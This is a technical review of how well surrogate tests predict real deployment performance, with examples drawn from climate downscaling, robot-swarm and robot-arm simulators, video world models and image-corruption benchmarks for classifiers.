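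The plain method minimises mistakes over all the development data. It puts the cut-off at 0.7 and makes errors on the last tenth of the line, so it outputs 0 for every deployment input. The second method uses *reweighting*, a common technique that gives more weight to development examples resembling the deployment inputs. The last tenth of the line then dominates its choice, so it outputs 1 for every deployment input. Two possible tests both use inputs between 0.9 and 1. The right answer is always 1 in test X and always 0 in test Y.

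| | Correct on test X | Correct on test Y |
|---|---|---|
| Plain method | 0% | 100% |
| Reweighted method | 100% | 0% |

A tester who had tried only the plain method would conclude that X is harder than Y and might use X as a cautious stand-in for it. But the reweighted method would score perfectly on X and then fail completely on Y.

The same test can be harder for one copy of a program than for another. In a mathematical analysis of a simple neural network, D'Amour and colleagues chose a small shift in the inputs to hurt one trained network. The shift tripled that network's error but barely affected an equally accurate network with different random starting weights. A noisier simulator or a blurrier photograph may well be harder for most systems, but testers who rely on a bound need it to be harder for the particular system they are testing.

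Testers can justify the premise by searching for the worst case separately for each system. If they can define a set of conditions that includes the real ones, and find the conditions in that set under which the system does worst, its loss in deployment can't be larger than its loss under those conditions. They still have to defend the claims that the set includes deployment and that their search found the worst case. Researchers also make a bounding argument when they test an auditing tool on a model trained to hide a trait as well as it can, and they have to make that argument separately for each tool.

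### Predicting hidden differences from visible ones

Worst-case limits are often too loose to help with a decision, and forecasts that ignore hidden differences are often wrong, so Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Beyond reweighting*, looked for something in between. They used two projects in which many laboratories had repeated the same social science experiments, with 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. For each pair of sites, they predicted the effect measured at the second site using the full results from the first but only the participants' characteristics from the second, such as age, gender, education, income and political views. They could check every prediction because the second site's results were available.

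They compared methods by their 95% prediction intervals, which should contain the second site's result 95 times in 100. Intervals calculated as if the two sites were alike missed the result too often. So did intervals adjusted for the participants' visible characteristics, which sometimes did even worse because they understated the remaining uncertainty. The experiments' effects differed between sites for reasons that these characteristics did not capture.

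Jin and colleagues then compared the visible and hidden differences on a common scale. Their *covariate shift* measure is the typical difference between two sites' average characteristics, in standard deviations. Their *conditional shift* measure is the difference in the effect that remains after adjusting for those characteristics, again in standard deviations. For most pairs of sites the hidden shift was smaller than the visible one, and it tended to be larger where the visible one was larger. This suggests a simple range for the result at a new site:

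adjusted estimate ± (visible shift × s)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the part of the outcome that the visible characteristics do not explain. If two groups typically differ by 0.2 standard deviations and *s* is 10 points, the range extends 2 points either side of the adjusted estimate. Intervals of this kind reached 95% coverage in most cases. Worst-case intervals also reached it, but they were much wider.

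Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which sites differ because of many small chance differences in recruitment and procedure. These shift visible and hidden characteristics by similar amounts, so the shift in the visible ones indicates the size of the overall shift. This is much like the exchangeability argument, but applied to characteristics of people instead of environments.

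The pattern can break down when someone has controlled the visible characteristics. If researchers recruit participants so that age, education and income match exactly across sites, the visible shift is zero, however large the hidden shift is. People who build surrogates often match visible characteristics on purpose. If a company adjusts its simulated customers until their ages, vocabulary and message lengths match those of its real customers, it can no longer use the match as evidence that the two groups respond alike. The method is therefore better suited to comparing real customers in two countries than to comparing real customers with simulated ones.

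Deliberately choosing varied groups seems to do less harm than deliberately matching them. Jin and colleagues also analysed a dataset with 13 groups of participants, which its researchers had chosen because they expected the groups to differ. The visible shift still exceeded the hidden one for most pairs, but by a wider margin, so the intervals were wider than necessary. All these data concern people's responses in experiments. A team that wants to forecast an AI system's scores this way should first test the relationship on pairs of deployments where it has both results.

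### One model's future as the truth

Global climate models calculate temperatures on a coarse grid, but city planners need local figures. In *statistical downscaling*, climate scientists use past weather records to learn how local temperatures relate to coarse model output, then apply that relation to the model's output for the future. They assume that the relation will stay the same as the climate warms, but they can't yet check this against weather records because the forecasts are for decades ahead.

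*The Stationarity Assumption in Statistical Downscaling*, from the US government climate laboratory GFDL, contrasts this practice with a "perfect model" test. Researchers treat a detailed climate model's output as the truth for both past and future. They blur the output to imitate a coarser model and fit the downscaling method to recover the lost detail in the past. Then they apply the method to the blurred future and compare the result with the original detailed future. The model is called "perfect" because its output serves as the truth in the test, though it may still contain errors.

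In one such test, researchers blurred daily maximum temperatures for the contiguous United States from a 25-kilometre grid to a 200-kilometre one. They fitted a downscaling method to the years 1979–2008 and tested it on 2086–2095. The average error over land was 18.5% larger than in the historical test in a simulated future about 5°C warmer than the past, and 38.6% larger in one about 7°C warmer.

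In the warmer future, the errors grew by less than 15% in Iowa but more than fivefold on the coast around Miami, although Iowa warmed by about 3°C more. Errors tended to grow when the new temperatures lay outside the range used to fit the method. Blurring mixes the steadier temperatures of the sea into those of the coast, which narrows the historical range there and makes it easier to exceed. *Some Pitfalls in Statistical Downscaling of Future Climate*, a 2018 paper on tests of this kind, reports that downscaling generally adds considerable value but sometimes fails badly, and that the usual evaluation on historical data could not have revealed those failures in advance.

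A failure in a perfect-model test counts heavily against a method. The test is easier than the real task in one important respect: the blurred input and the "truth" come from the same model, so the method does not have to correct that model's errors about the real climate. The mechanism behind the failure also applies to the real task, because real warming will push temperatures beyond the historical range too.

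A success is weaker evidence because it shows that the method can work in one model's version of a warmer world, while real coasts may change in ways the model misses. Researchers can repeat the test, treating other models as the truth, but the 1/(K + 1) rule applies only if the real climate is like another draw from the same pool, which is hard to defend if the models share code or assumptions. The pseudo-reality in the robot swarm experiments is a similar test, except that roboticists can run the real swarm the same week and check the prediction.

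## Simulators as stand-ins for physical robots

Most of the paired evidence on simulators comes from robot swarms and robot arms, and the simulator has a different role in each. Researchers usually develop swarm controllers in one simulator and test them in another. Most of the arm controllers they test were trained on recordings of real robots, so any simulator differs from their training data.

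### Designing in simulator A and testing in simulator B

A design method's search involves chance, so researchers run the method several times in simulator A. They then test the winning controllers in simulator B, the pseudo-reality, to see whether scores drop and whether there is a *rank inversion*, in which one method's controllers beat another's in A but lose to them in B.

Roboticists had seen both effects on real robots and usually explained them by reality being more complex than any simulator. Ligot and Birattari challenged this explanation in *On Mimicking the Effects of the Reality Gap with Simulation-Only Experiments* (2018). They started from a published experiment with 20 real robots that compared two design methods, EvoStick and Vanilla. EvoStick evolves a neural network that turns sensor readings directly into wheel speeds. In each generation, it keeps the best 20 of 100 networks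 and replaces the other 80 with randomly altered copies of those 20. Vanilla assembles a controller from twelve hand-written modules, such as walking at random or checking whether the floor is black. EvoStick's controllers outperformed Vanilla's in simulation but did worse on the robots.

Ligot and Birattari then adjusted the noise settings of simulator A by trial and error, stopping at the first version that reproduced this inversion, which became simulator B. They wanted the difference between the two simulators to be as simple as possible.

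| Noise setting | Simulator A | Simulator B | Range sampled later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel speed | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0–0.20 |
| Proximity sensors | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0–0.10 |
| Light sensors | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0–1.50 |
| Ground sensors | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0–0.10 |
| Chance of failing to locate a neighbour | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.70–1.00 |

B is the same program as A with three numbers changed, yet moving controllers from A to B produced both the drop and the inversion. In a follow-up, *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap* (2020), Ligot and Birattari also designed controllers in B and tested them in A. They report that a drop occurs even when the pseudo-reality, the simulator used for testing, cannot be the more complex of the two. They attribute the drop to overfitting, in which a controller adapts too closely to the simulator it was designed in.

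Experiments with real robots give this some support. Hasselmann and colleagues included an unoptimised controller that makes the robots wander at random. It scored about the same in simulation and reality, while the evolved networks' scores collapsed on the real robots. The simulator was therefore accurate enough for a controller that had not been optimised in it.

Choosing B by trial and error doesn't weaken the argument about complexity, because one example is enough to show that a drop can occur without a more complex reality. The choice matters much more for forecasting. Ligot and Birattari already knew which method had won on the robots when they chose B, so B's agreement with the robots was not a prediction.

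In the follow-up, Ligot and Birattari tried to remove this weakness by drawing simulators at random from the ranges in the last column, which include simulators with less noise than A. The drop appeared again. But they later acknowledged that they had tuned those ranges too, to match the same two methods on the same two tasks. To find out whether B predicts anything, they needed real scores that they had not used to choose it.

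### A thousand controllers on real robots

Ligot and Birattari therefore collected 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies, all designed for simulator A and tested on the same model of small wheeled robot. The controllers came from 18 design methods, including programming by hand, and covered 45 tasks, with 1,385 real runs in total. For each run, the researchers started the simulated robots in the same positions as the real ones and compared several forecasts of the real score, including the controller's score in A, its score in B, and its score in a single simulator drawn at random from the ranges above.

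They measured the error of a forecast as

error = ((forecast − real) ÷ real)²

The median error was 1.0 for simulator A, 0.26 for B and 0.41 for a random simulator. The first row below gives the square roots of these figures, which are easier to interpret. For the other two rows, the researchers took all 43,520 pairs in which both controllers came from the same study and checked which controller each forecast predicted would perform better.

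| | Simulator A | Simulator B | One random simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error, as a share of the real score | 100% | 51% | 64% |
| Pairs in the right order | 47% | 54% | 51% |
| Average loss from trusting the forecast, as a share of the better score | 26% | 22% | 24% |

Simulator B did best on every measure. It roughly halved the typical error compared with the common practice of quoting the home score. But it predicted rankings barely better than chance, and the home score did slightly worse than chance.

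Nearly all the improvement in accuracy came from evolved neural networks, which made up about half of the controllers. Their scores in A were typically about six times their real scores. Their typical error fell from around 510% of the real score in A to 100% in B. For controllers assembled from modules, it fell only from 32% to 30%, and for those written by people, from 28% to 24%.

The rankings show the same pattern. When the two controllers came from different families, such as an evolved network and a modular controller, B ranked them correctly 67% of the time, against 51% for A. When they came from the same family, as 62% of the pairs did, B was right 46% of the time and A 45%. An engineer can therefore use B to detect that evolved networks are fragile, but not to choose between two of them. Anyone who already knew that evolved networks tend to fail on real robots could have guessed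 the order of many mixed pairs without a simulator, and the study does not compare B with that guess.

The trouble with similar controllers may come partly from the real scores, since most controllers had only one real run, and a lucky or unlucky run can reverse the order of two that are close. There may also have been little real difference to predict. Hasselmann and colleagues, whose data are part of the collection, compared nine ways of evolving networks on five tasks. The methods differed somewhat in simulation, but those differences disappeared on the robots, where all nine did only marginally better than random wandering.

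The collection is also less independent of simulator B than its size suggests. Ligot and Birattari had tuned B to reproduce EvoStick's failure, and the evolved networks came from EvoStick and nine related methods. The result is good evidence that B will reveal the failure of the next evolved network on these robots, but weaker evidence that it will do the same for other kinds of robot or controller.

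Other researchers have used pseudo-reality in place of robot experiments. *Modular automatic design of collective behaviors for robots* compared a family of modular methods with a neuro-evolutionary one and found that the modular methods lost less performance in pseudo-reality. B usually predicts this kind of comparison correctly. *Iterative improvement in the automatic modular design of robot swarms* uses the size of the performance drop in pseudo-reality to indicate how reliably a controller will transfer to real robots. The 2022 results give much less support for using the drop this way to compare modular methods with each other.

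### Better forecasts without a better copy of reality

Although B gave better forecasts than A, controllers designed in B did no better on real robots. Ligot and Birattari tested whether B was more realistic and therefore better for designing controllers. They designed 40 controllers in each simulator, using EvoStick and a modular method called Chocolate on two tasks, and then ran all 80 on real swarms. EvoStick's controllers lost 81% of their simulated score when they came from A and 86% when they came from B. Chocolate's lost 29% and 25%, respectively. The differences between A and B are well within the margin of error.

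B is useful as a test because the team hasn't used it for design. If the team starts designing in B, it needs a new simulator for testing.

Ligot and Birattari also looked for a rule that would help others choose a pseudo-reality. They measured how far each randomly drawn simulator's settings were from A's and compared this distance with the quality of the simulator's forecasts. Errors fell slightly as the distance grew and rose again at the largest distances. The correlations were all between −0.03 and 0.03, so the distance is almost useless for predicting whether a particular simulator will forecast well.

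Using several simulators helped more. Taking the median score from 50 random simulators, instead of the score from one, reduced the median error from 0.41 to about 0.30, and most of the benefit came from the first ten. The hand-picked simulator B had a median error of 0.26, slightly better than any number of random ones. A team without real results to guide its choice could reasonably use ten to thirty random simulators, although it would still have to choose the ranges.

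### Arms that learned from real recordings

Many recent controllers for robot arms are *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that receive camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the marker in the cup", and output arm movements. They learn largely from recordings of people steering real arms. Because nobody optimised these controllers in the simulator, it can't overstate their performance in the way that simulator A overstated that of the evolved networks. The more common problem is that the controller fails in simulation at tasks it can do in reality, because the simulated images look slightly wrong.

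*Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation* (2025) gives poor correlation with real results as the main reason researchers seldom evaluate controllers in simulation. To improve that correlation, Li and colleagues developed SIMPLER, a collection of simulated environments for two types of robot and eight families of tasks. They identified two main obstacles: differences in how the arm responds to commands and in how the scene looks. They reduced both without building an exact copy of each real scene. In more than 1,500 paired evaluations of controllers trained on real data, they found a strong correlation between simulated and real performance. However, a correlation across controllers depends on the number of controllers, which is far smaller than the number of evaluations.

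SIMPLER's success did not carry over well to later controllers, so a paired evaluation on one generation of controllers may be a poor guide to the next. To make its scenes look realistic, SIMPLER pastes the simulated arm and objects onto a photograph of the real background. Jain, Zhang and colleagues, in *POLARIS*, point out that this works only while the camera stays still, and most recent controllers also use a camera on the robot's moving wrist. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five recent controllers in SIMPLER and on a real arm, and found an average correlation of only 0.40 between the two.

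### PolaRiS and its tuned copies

Jain and colleagues built PolaRiS to handle moving cameras. A user films a real scene for a few minutes, and software uses Gaussian splatting to turn the video into a three-dimensional model made of many small coloured discs. The simulator can draw this model from any angle, and it uses a separate mesh of surfaces to handle collisions. Another program generates the loose objects from photographs. Setting up a new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work.

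Jain and colleagues ran five controllers 20 times in each of six real environments, for a total of 600 real trials, and also ran more than 93,000 simulated trials. The average correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.83. The simulator matched the controllers' real rankings better than their absolute scores, where Jain and colleagues acknowledge much room for improvement. One controller did much worse in the simulator than its real performance would suggest.

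PolaRiS trained a copy of each controller for 1,000 more steps on a mixture of its original data and about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes, then ran the copy in the simulator and the original on the robot. Without the extra training, the correlation between simulated and real results was too low to rank the controllers accurately. PolaRiS is therefore useful mainly to people who can retrain the controller they want to evaluate. It also depends on retraining affecting all controllers in much the same way.

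The study also tested only five controllers. With so few, the usual 95% interval for a single correlation of 0.83 runs from about −0.2 to 0.99. The correlation was at least 0.81 in each of the six environments, which is some reassurance, but all six involve the same five controllers. Jain and colleagues calculated their reported intervals by resampling trials, so those intervals show how precisely the team measured these five controllers, not how well the simulator would rank five others.

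LIBERO, an older simulated benchmark often used to compare vision-language-action models, poorly predicted how the same five controllers would perform on real robots. Its scenes are hand-built and do not copy real ones, so the team trained each controller on the benchmark's own demonstrations, for up to 50,000 steps, and then ran it 4,500 times. Nearly all the controllers scored between 90% and 95%, although their real performance ranged from poor to very good. So much training in the simulator had made weak and strong controllers almost indistinguishable there. Another substitute for real trials, measuring how closely a controller's movements match recorded human ones, also correlated poorly with real performance.

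### The right order at the wrong level

*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.911 over seven tasks, the highest among these studies of reconstructed scenes. Its system also builds a simulated scene from video, but it needs only one video and estimates properties such as mass and friction automatically. On four easier tasks, the team tested five general-purpose controllers without further training. On three harder tasks, it tested three controllers that had each been trained on 50 real demonstrations of the task. None of the controllers was trained on simulated data.

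A correlation across three controllers is very weak evidence. If simulated and real scores were unrelated and normally distributed, about one in seven sets of three controllers would still give a correlation above 0.9. The rank violations are more informative here because they reflect how much real success a ranking mistake would lose. Their average was 0.018, or about two percentage points of real success.

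The two groups of tasks show that a correlation gives little information about the success rates themselves. The averages below are calculated from the success rates Ranawaka and colleagues list for every controller and task.

| | Average correlation | Average difference between simulated and real success |
|---|---|---|
| Four easier tasks, five controllers each | 0.92 | 9 points |
| Three harder tasks, three controllers each | 0.90 | 36 points |

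On one easy task, putting a marker in a cup, the five controllers succeeded in 40, 92, 28, 88 and 88% of real attempts and in 40, 88, 28, 88 and 80% of simulated ones. On one of the harder tasks, stacking dishes, three controllers succeeded in 100, 100 and 40% of real attempts but in only 34, 64 and 0% of simulated ones. A buyer could still have used the simulated dish-stacking results to choose well among the three, but a factory manager using them to decide whether the arm was ready for work would have rejected a controller that never failed in the real trials.

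The simulator's excessive difficulty affects long tasks most, because a controller that fails at the first step never reaches the later ones. Ranawaka and colleagues therefore started some simulated trials partway through, for example with the drawer already open. The average correlation on the harder tasks rose from 0.90 to 0.95, and the average difference in level fell from 36 to 17 points. But these trials compared part of a task in simulation with the whole task in reality. The levels may have come closer only because the easier simulated task offset the excessive difficulty, and nobody could know how far into the task to start without the real results.

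The team also tested its controllers in PolaRiS without the extra training that PolaRiS normally uses. The correlation between simulated and real results averaged about 0.31 across six tasks. It couldn't be calculated for the seventh, because every controller scored zero in the simulator. On a task that involved putting a cup in a bowl, the controller that came last in reality came first in PolaRiS. These results confirm how much PolaRiS depends on the extra training, but they aren't a fair comparison of the two systems, since Jain and colleagues designed PolaRiS to be used with that training.

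### What raises the correlation

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* compares three simulators (SIMPLER, VLA-Arena and REALM) on the same controllers, which makes it easier to see what separates a good stand-in from a poor one. The researchers ran five controllers on nine tabletop tasks in the simulators and on a real arm, for a total of 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real trials. They varied the tasks in four ways, by changing the lighting or image quality, the object positions, the instruction wording, or the object itself. Where a simulator needed new tasks, all the controllers received the same extra training on them.

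REALM had the highest average correlation, 0.79, against 0.73 for VLA-Arena and 0.40 for SIMPLER. Within these averages, the correlations differed widely between kinds of change. VLA-Arena ranked the five controllers correctly when the wording changed, but its ranking was unrelated to the real one when the lighting or image quality changed. A developer who wants to know how a controller performs in poor light should therefore look for a correlation measured in poor light.

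On the real arm, unfamiliar objects lowered success the most, followed by new positions and then new wording, while changes in appearance hardly mattered. REALM was the only simulator that reproduced this order. In VLA-Arena, new positions lowered success far more than unfamiliar objects did, and SIMPLER had no test with unfamiliar objects. The researchers conclude that a simulator ranks controllers better if it makes them fail for realistic reasons. This is plausible, but three simulators are too few to establish it. The real rankings are also uncertain because each controller had only about 45 real trials for each kind of change, which gives a success rate near 50% a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

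Extra training in the simulator helped here too. Training the controllers on a few simulated demonstrations of the test tasks raised REALM's average correlation from 0.79 to 0.88 and lowered the average rank violation from 0.030 to 0.015. Some controllers scored lower in simulation after the training, but the scores became more informative, probably because they depended less on how well each controller coped with simulated images.

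Too much training reversed part of the benefit. Ten demonstrations per task worked better than five, but with twenty the simulator was worse at showing which changes do the most damage than it had been with no training. Jain and colleagues likewise found that a few hundred steps improved the correlation, 1,000 worked reliably, and much longer training lowered the correlation. LIBERO may be an extreme case of the same effect. Both teams identified the best amount of training by comparing simulated results with real ones, much as Ligot and Birattari chose simulator B. Anyone using the same amount for new controllers should first check it on a few real trials.

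### Appearance, control and physics

Researchers can make a simulator more faithful in how it looks, how the arm responds to commands, or how objects move and collide. Appearance seems to matter most for controllers that learned from real images. Jain and colleagues ran experiments with a real arm in the loop to separate visual errors from motion errors, and the results suggested that visual mismatch was the main cause of failure. Small lighting differences and missing shadows between objects, which people barely notice, changed how well the controllers did.

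The team then made the simulated images less realistic by replacing the splats with conventional computer graphics and, in other versions, removing the textures from the background and objects. Once the controllers were retrained, all versions still gave a reasonable correlation, though the splats gave the highest. Retraining and realistic images can therefore partly substitute for each other, so a team that can't retrain its controllers has more reason to make its simulated images realistic.

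The evidence on control is less direct. Li and colleagues named control as one of the two main obstacles, and *REALM A Real to Sim Aligned Benchmark for Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2025) lists realistic robot control and high-quality images as main features of its simulator. Jain and colleagues partly avoided the problem by using only controllers that specify the position of each joint, because small errors build up faster when a controller specifies speeds. Their correlation may not hold for controllers that specify speeds.

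Moderate errors in a simulator's physics affect the scores it predicts more than how it ranks controllers. Jain and colleagues randomly changed the friction and mass of objects by up to 20%, and the settings that govern the arm's response by up to 10%. Every controller's simulated score fell, but the correlation with real scores stayed at 0.76 or higher.

In the swarm experiments, by contrast, the simulator's crude friction probably contributed to the failure of evolved networks on real robots. The difference may be that those networks evolved in the simulator and could exploit its errors, while arm controllers trained on real recordings could not. Accurate physics is likely to matter more for arms when the controller has trained in simulation, or when the task involves soft materials such as cloth or rope, which PolaRiS did not test.

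In another experiment, *A Practical Recipe* replaced the banana in one REALM task with corn, a carrot and three other objects. This changed the controllers' success rates but not their ranking. The paper infers that the choice of simulator matters more than an exact match between objects. One task can't settle this, but the result suggests that testers who only want a ranking don't need to reproduce every object on the table.

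### Video models in place of physics

A *world model* here is a neural network trained on video to predict what a camera will see after the robot makes a given movement. It can replace the simulator. The controller receives a generated image and chooses a movement, and the world model generates the next image. People then watch the resulting video to judge whether the robot succeeded. No one has to build a scene or specify the friction of a cup, but nothing forces the generated objects to obey physical laws.

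Jain and colleagues tried this with Ctrl-World, a world model that anyone can download. It often generated impossible events when the arm touched an object, which made the videos hard to score and led to ranking mistakes. The average rank violation was 0.23, meaning that the misranked controllers had substantially different real scores.

The company Runway obtained much better results with its own world model, GWM-1. Runway's *accelerating robot policy evaluation* reports a correlation of 0.95 between simulated and real success across eight controllers. About ten people graded each video, giving more than 16,000 ratings. Eight controllers support a firmer conclusion than three or five, and the usual 95% interval for this correlation runs from about 0.74 to 0.99. The two results show that world models differ too much for evidence about one to apply to another. A model that generates convincing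 video may still be wrong about whether a gripper holds or drops a cup, and the score depends on such outcomes.

### Improvements measured in both places

All these correlations compare different controllers, so they can't show whether a gain in the simulator carries over to the robot. Ranawaka and colleagues provide some direct evidence by also training controllers on simulated demonstrations and testing them both in the simulator and on the robot. They trained one version on a copy of the real objects and another on that copy plus nine variants with different shapes and surfaces. The table shows how many percentage points the variants added to the success rate with the original objects.

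| Robot and task | Gain in the simulator | Gain on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Two arms, stacking dishes | 9 | 4 |
| Two arms, putting a pot on a stove | 15 | 8 |
| Two arms, throwing away rubbish | 0 | 28 |
| One arm, stacking dishes | 8 | 8 |
| One arm, storing a marker | 40 | 16 |
| One arm, throwing away rubbish | 40 | 20 |

The variants raised the success rate on the robot in all six cases and in simulation in five. The simulated gains missed the real ones by 14 points on average, no better than a forecast of no gain in every case. Some of this error is noise, since each success rate rests on only about 25 trials. But the error in the third row has a clear cause. Without the variants, the controller already succeeded in 97% of simulated attempts, leaving almost no room for improvement, while on the robot it had never succeeded.

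These controllers were tested in the same simulator they were trained in, so their simulated results are home scores, like those of the swarm controllers in A. A simulator not used in training might have better predicted how they would perform on physical robots.

Averaging over more tasks seems to help. In another experiment, Ranawaka and colleagues trained a general-purpose controller on simulated demonstrations of 13 tasks. Its average success on those tasks rose by 31 points in the simulator and 18 on the robot. The simulated gain was too large, but it was closer to the real gain than a forecast of no change. On seven tasks the demonstrations did not cover, average success fell by 4 points in the simulator and stayed the same on the robot.

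## Artificial and natural changes in datasets

To estimate how well an image classifier will perform in fog, a tester can use a short program to add fog to the test photographs. A photograph of a bus still shows a bus after the fog is added, so the images don't need new labels. The tester measures how much accuracy falls and uses that drop to predict the drop in real fog.

Most of the evidence on such forecasts concerns ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs that classifiers sort into 1,000 categories. The usual set of artificial changes is ImageNet-C. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2020) explains that it applies 15 kinds of damage, called corruptions, to ImageNet's test photographs, each at five levels of severity. Three add random noise, four blur the image, four imitate weather or bright light, and four are digital changes such as pixelation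 and heavy compression. The ordinary test photographs are the home setting, the damaged ones are the surrogate, and the target is a set of unaltered photographs that people took under different conditions.

### Robustness beyond what accuracy predicts

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. The artificial conditions included 38 types of image corruption, as well as adversarial examples, images with tiny changes calculated to make a classifier fail. The natural ones included video frames, photographs of objects in unusual scenes, and ImageNetV2, a second test set made by repeating ImageNet's original collection procedure.

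More accurate classifiers tend to do better on every test, so Taori and colleagues needed a measure that separates robustness from general accuracy. They fitted a line through the results of 78 classifiers that had no special robustness training. The line gives β, the accuracy on the shifted test that one would expect from a classifier's home accuracy. The *effective robustness* of a classifier is the amount by which it beats that expectation:

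effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(home accuracy)

In their example, one classifier falls from 80% accuracy on the original test to 75% on the shifted test, and another falls from 90% to 76%. Suppose ordinary classifiers with the same original accuracies score 69% and 81% on the shifted test (these two numbers are invented). The first classifier then has an effective robustness of +6 points and the second −5, although the second is still slightly more accurate on the shifted test.

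A robustness method can therefore raise effective robustness and still make a classifier less accurate on shifted data. Adversarial training did this in one of the video tests, which scored each classifier on the worst of several neighbouring frames. Adversarially trained classifiers were 6.7 points above the line on average. But when Taori and colleagues compared such classifiers with ordinarily trained versions of the same network, the adversarially trained ones were 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames.

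Effective robustness to the corruptions poorly predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 across the classifiers that had either robustness training or extra data. For resistance to adversarial examples, it was −0.05. The correlations were weak partly because there was little to predict, since even the classifiers that stood out on the natural datasets were only one or two points above the line. But a developer who saw a large gain on the corruptions and expected another on new photographs would have been disappointed.

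The main exception was training on much larger and more varied datasets, which helped on several natural shifts, but the gains were small and unreliable. In the best case on ImageNetV2, a classifier trained with 300 million additional images lost 7.5 points instead of the 8.6 the line predicted. Another classifier trained on the same images did slightly worse than the line predicted.

Taori and colleagues did not rule out that particular corruptions might predict better than the average over all corruptions. Brightness changes and one kind of blur correlated more strongly with the natural datasets. However, classifiers trained on brightened or blurred images showed no substantial effective robustness on those datasets, so the stronger correlation did not predict the effect of such training.

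### Real blur and French shopfronts

ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs that nobody chose for blur or fog, so resistance to blur may have been irrelevant to it. Basart and colleagues therefore tested the corruptions against the kind of shift they imitate. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr by searching for the names of ImageNet objects plus the word "blurry".

They started with ResNet-50, a standard classifier that mislabels 24% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. It mislabelled 65% of the artificially blurred photographs and 59% of the naturally blurred ones. They then made changes to the classifier or its training and measured each version on both blurred sets. The table shows how many percentage points each change took off the error rate.

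| Change to ResNet-50 | Simulated blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix and DeepAugment together | 20 | 7.0 |
| AugMix (random chains of simple image edits) | 11 | 4.3 |
| DeepAugment (images distorted by a neural network) | 10 | 4.5 |
| Ten times as many labelled images | 6 | 3.9 |
| Training images redrawn in artistic styles | 4 | 2.0 |
| Extra attention layers | 3 | 2.2 |
| Training images with speckle noise | 3 | 1.8 |
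| Training on adversarial examples | −9 | −12.9 |

This is direct evidence about interventions. The simulated blur correctly predicted the direction of the effect in all eight cases and came close on their order, but it greatly overestimated their size. The real improvements were between a third and three-quarters of the simulated ones, and the largest simulated gains shrank the most. With 1,000 photographs, each real error rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the order of the changes that gained about 2 points is uncertain.

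General accuracy can't explain the best result. On a 200-category version of ImageNet, the classifier trained with both AugMix and DeepAugment misclassified 8.0% of ordinary photographs, compared with 7.9% for the original classifier.

The same training methods made little difference when the change was geographic. Basart and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise 20 types of business from street photographs of shopfronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico. The error rate was 27% on new photographs from those countries and 57% on photographs from France. The French figure was 55% with AugMix and 59% with DeepAugment. French shopfronts differ in architecture and design, and training on distorted images doesn't show a classifier those differences. Photographs from an older camera, by contrast, raised the original classifier's error by little more than a percentage point.

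Drawings, toys and embroidery of ImageNet objects are an intermediate case. Nothing in ImageNet-C imitates embroidery, yet AugMix and DeepAugment together lowered the error rate on such images from 64% to 53%. Basart and colleagues suggest that distorted training images make a classifier rely less on texture, which helps with both blur and embroidery. Taori and colleagues' analysis of the same dataset agrees with this result, putting the combined method 11 points above their line.

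Their findings conflict only if robustness is a single quantity that any hard test can measure. Basart and colleagues conclude that it has several components. On that view, results on simulated blur can track results on real blur, and sometimes on other shifts that hurt classifiers by the same mechanism, without predicting performance on images from France. Someone who wants a forecast for a foggy harbour should use the fog results rather than the average over 15 corruptions.

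A benchmark's average score also depends on which corruptions its makers included. A classifier that improves only on blur gains on four of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, and would gain on a larger share if the benchmark included more kinds of blur. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) proposes grouping corruptions into categories by how much they overlap. It finds that the number of categories a benchmark covers, how evenly it covers them, and the number of corruptions it contains all affect how well its scores correlate with robustness to natural shifts.

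### Accuracy on the line

Taori's line fitted the ordinary classifiers very well, accounting for nearly all the variation in shifted accuracy on ImageNetV2. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined how common such a close fit is, using more than 3,000 trained models. They plotted each model's accuracy on the original test data against its accuracy on shifted data and measured the fit with R², the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for.

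| Home data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images, ten categories) | A new test set collected in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, models first trained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
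| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

The line is straightest after a *probit* transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100% so that an improvement from 98% to 99% counts as larger than one from 50% to 51%. Simple statistical classifiers fell on the same lines as large neural networks. Training a model for longer, or on more data of the same kind, changed its position along the line but rarely moved it off the line.

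When models' scores on the shifted data closely follow a line when plotted against their scores on the original test set, the original scores are a hard baseline to beat for ranking models. An altered dataset improves on that ranking only if it shows which models will fall above or below the line. The original scores alone don't give the size of the drop, because fitting the line requires testing several models on the shifted data.

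Miller and colleagues give a simple mathematical model in which such a line appears. Each of two categories is a round cloud of points in a space with *d* dimensions, and a classifier separates the clouds with a flat boundary. In deployment, the distance between the centres of the clouds is multiplied by α, the spread of each cloud is multiplied by γ, and the centres also move in a random direction. Then

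probit(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(home accuracy)

with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 95% accuracy at home will score about 88% on the shifted data, and one with 80% will score about 72%. The random movement hardly matters because, in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the one direction the classifier uses. This depends on the shift having no connection with what the classifiers have learned. If the change happens to affect exactly the features that some of them rely on, the line can disappear.

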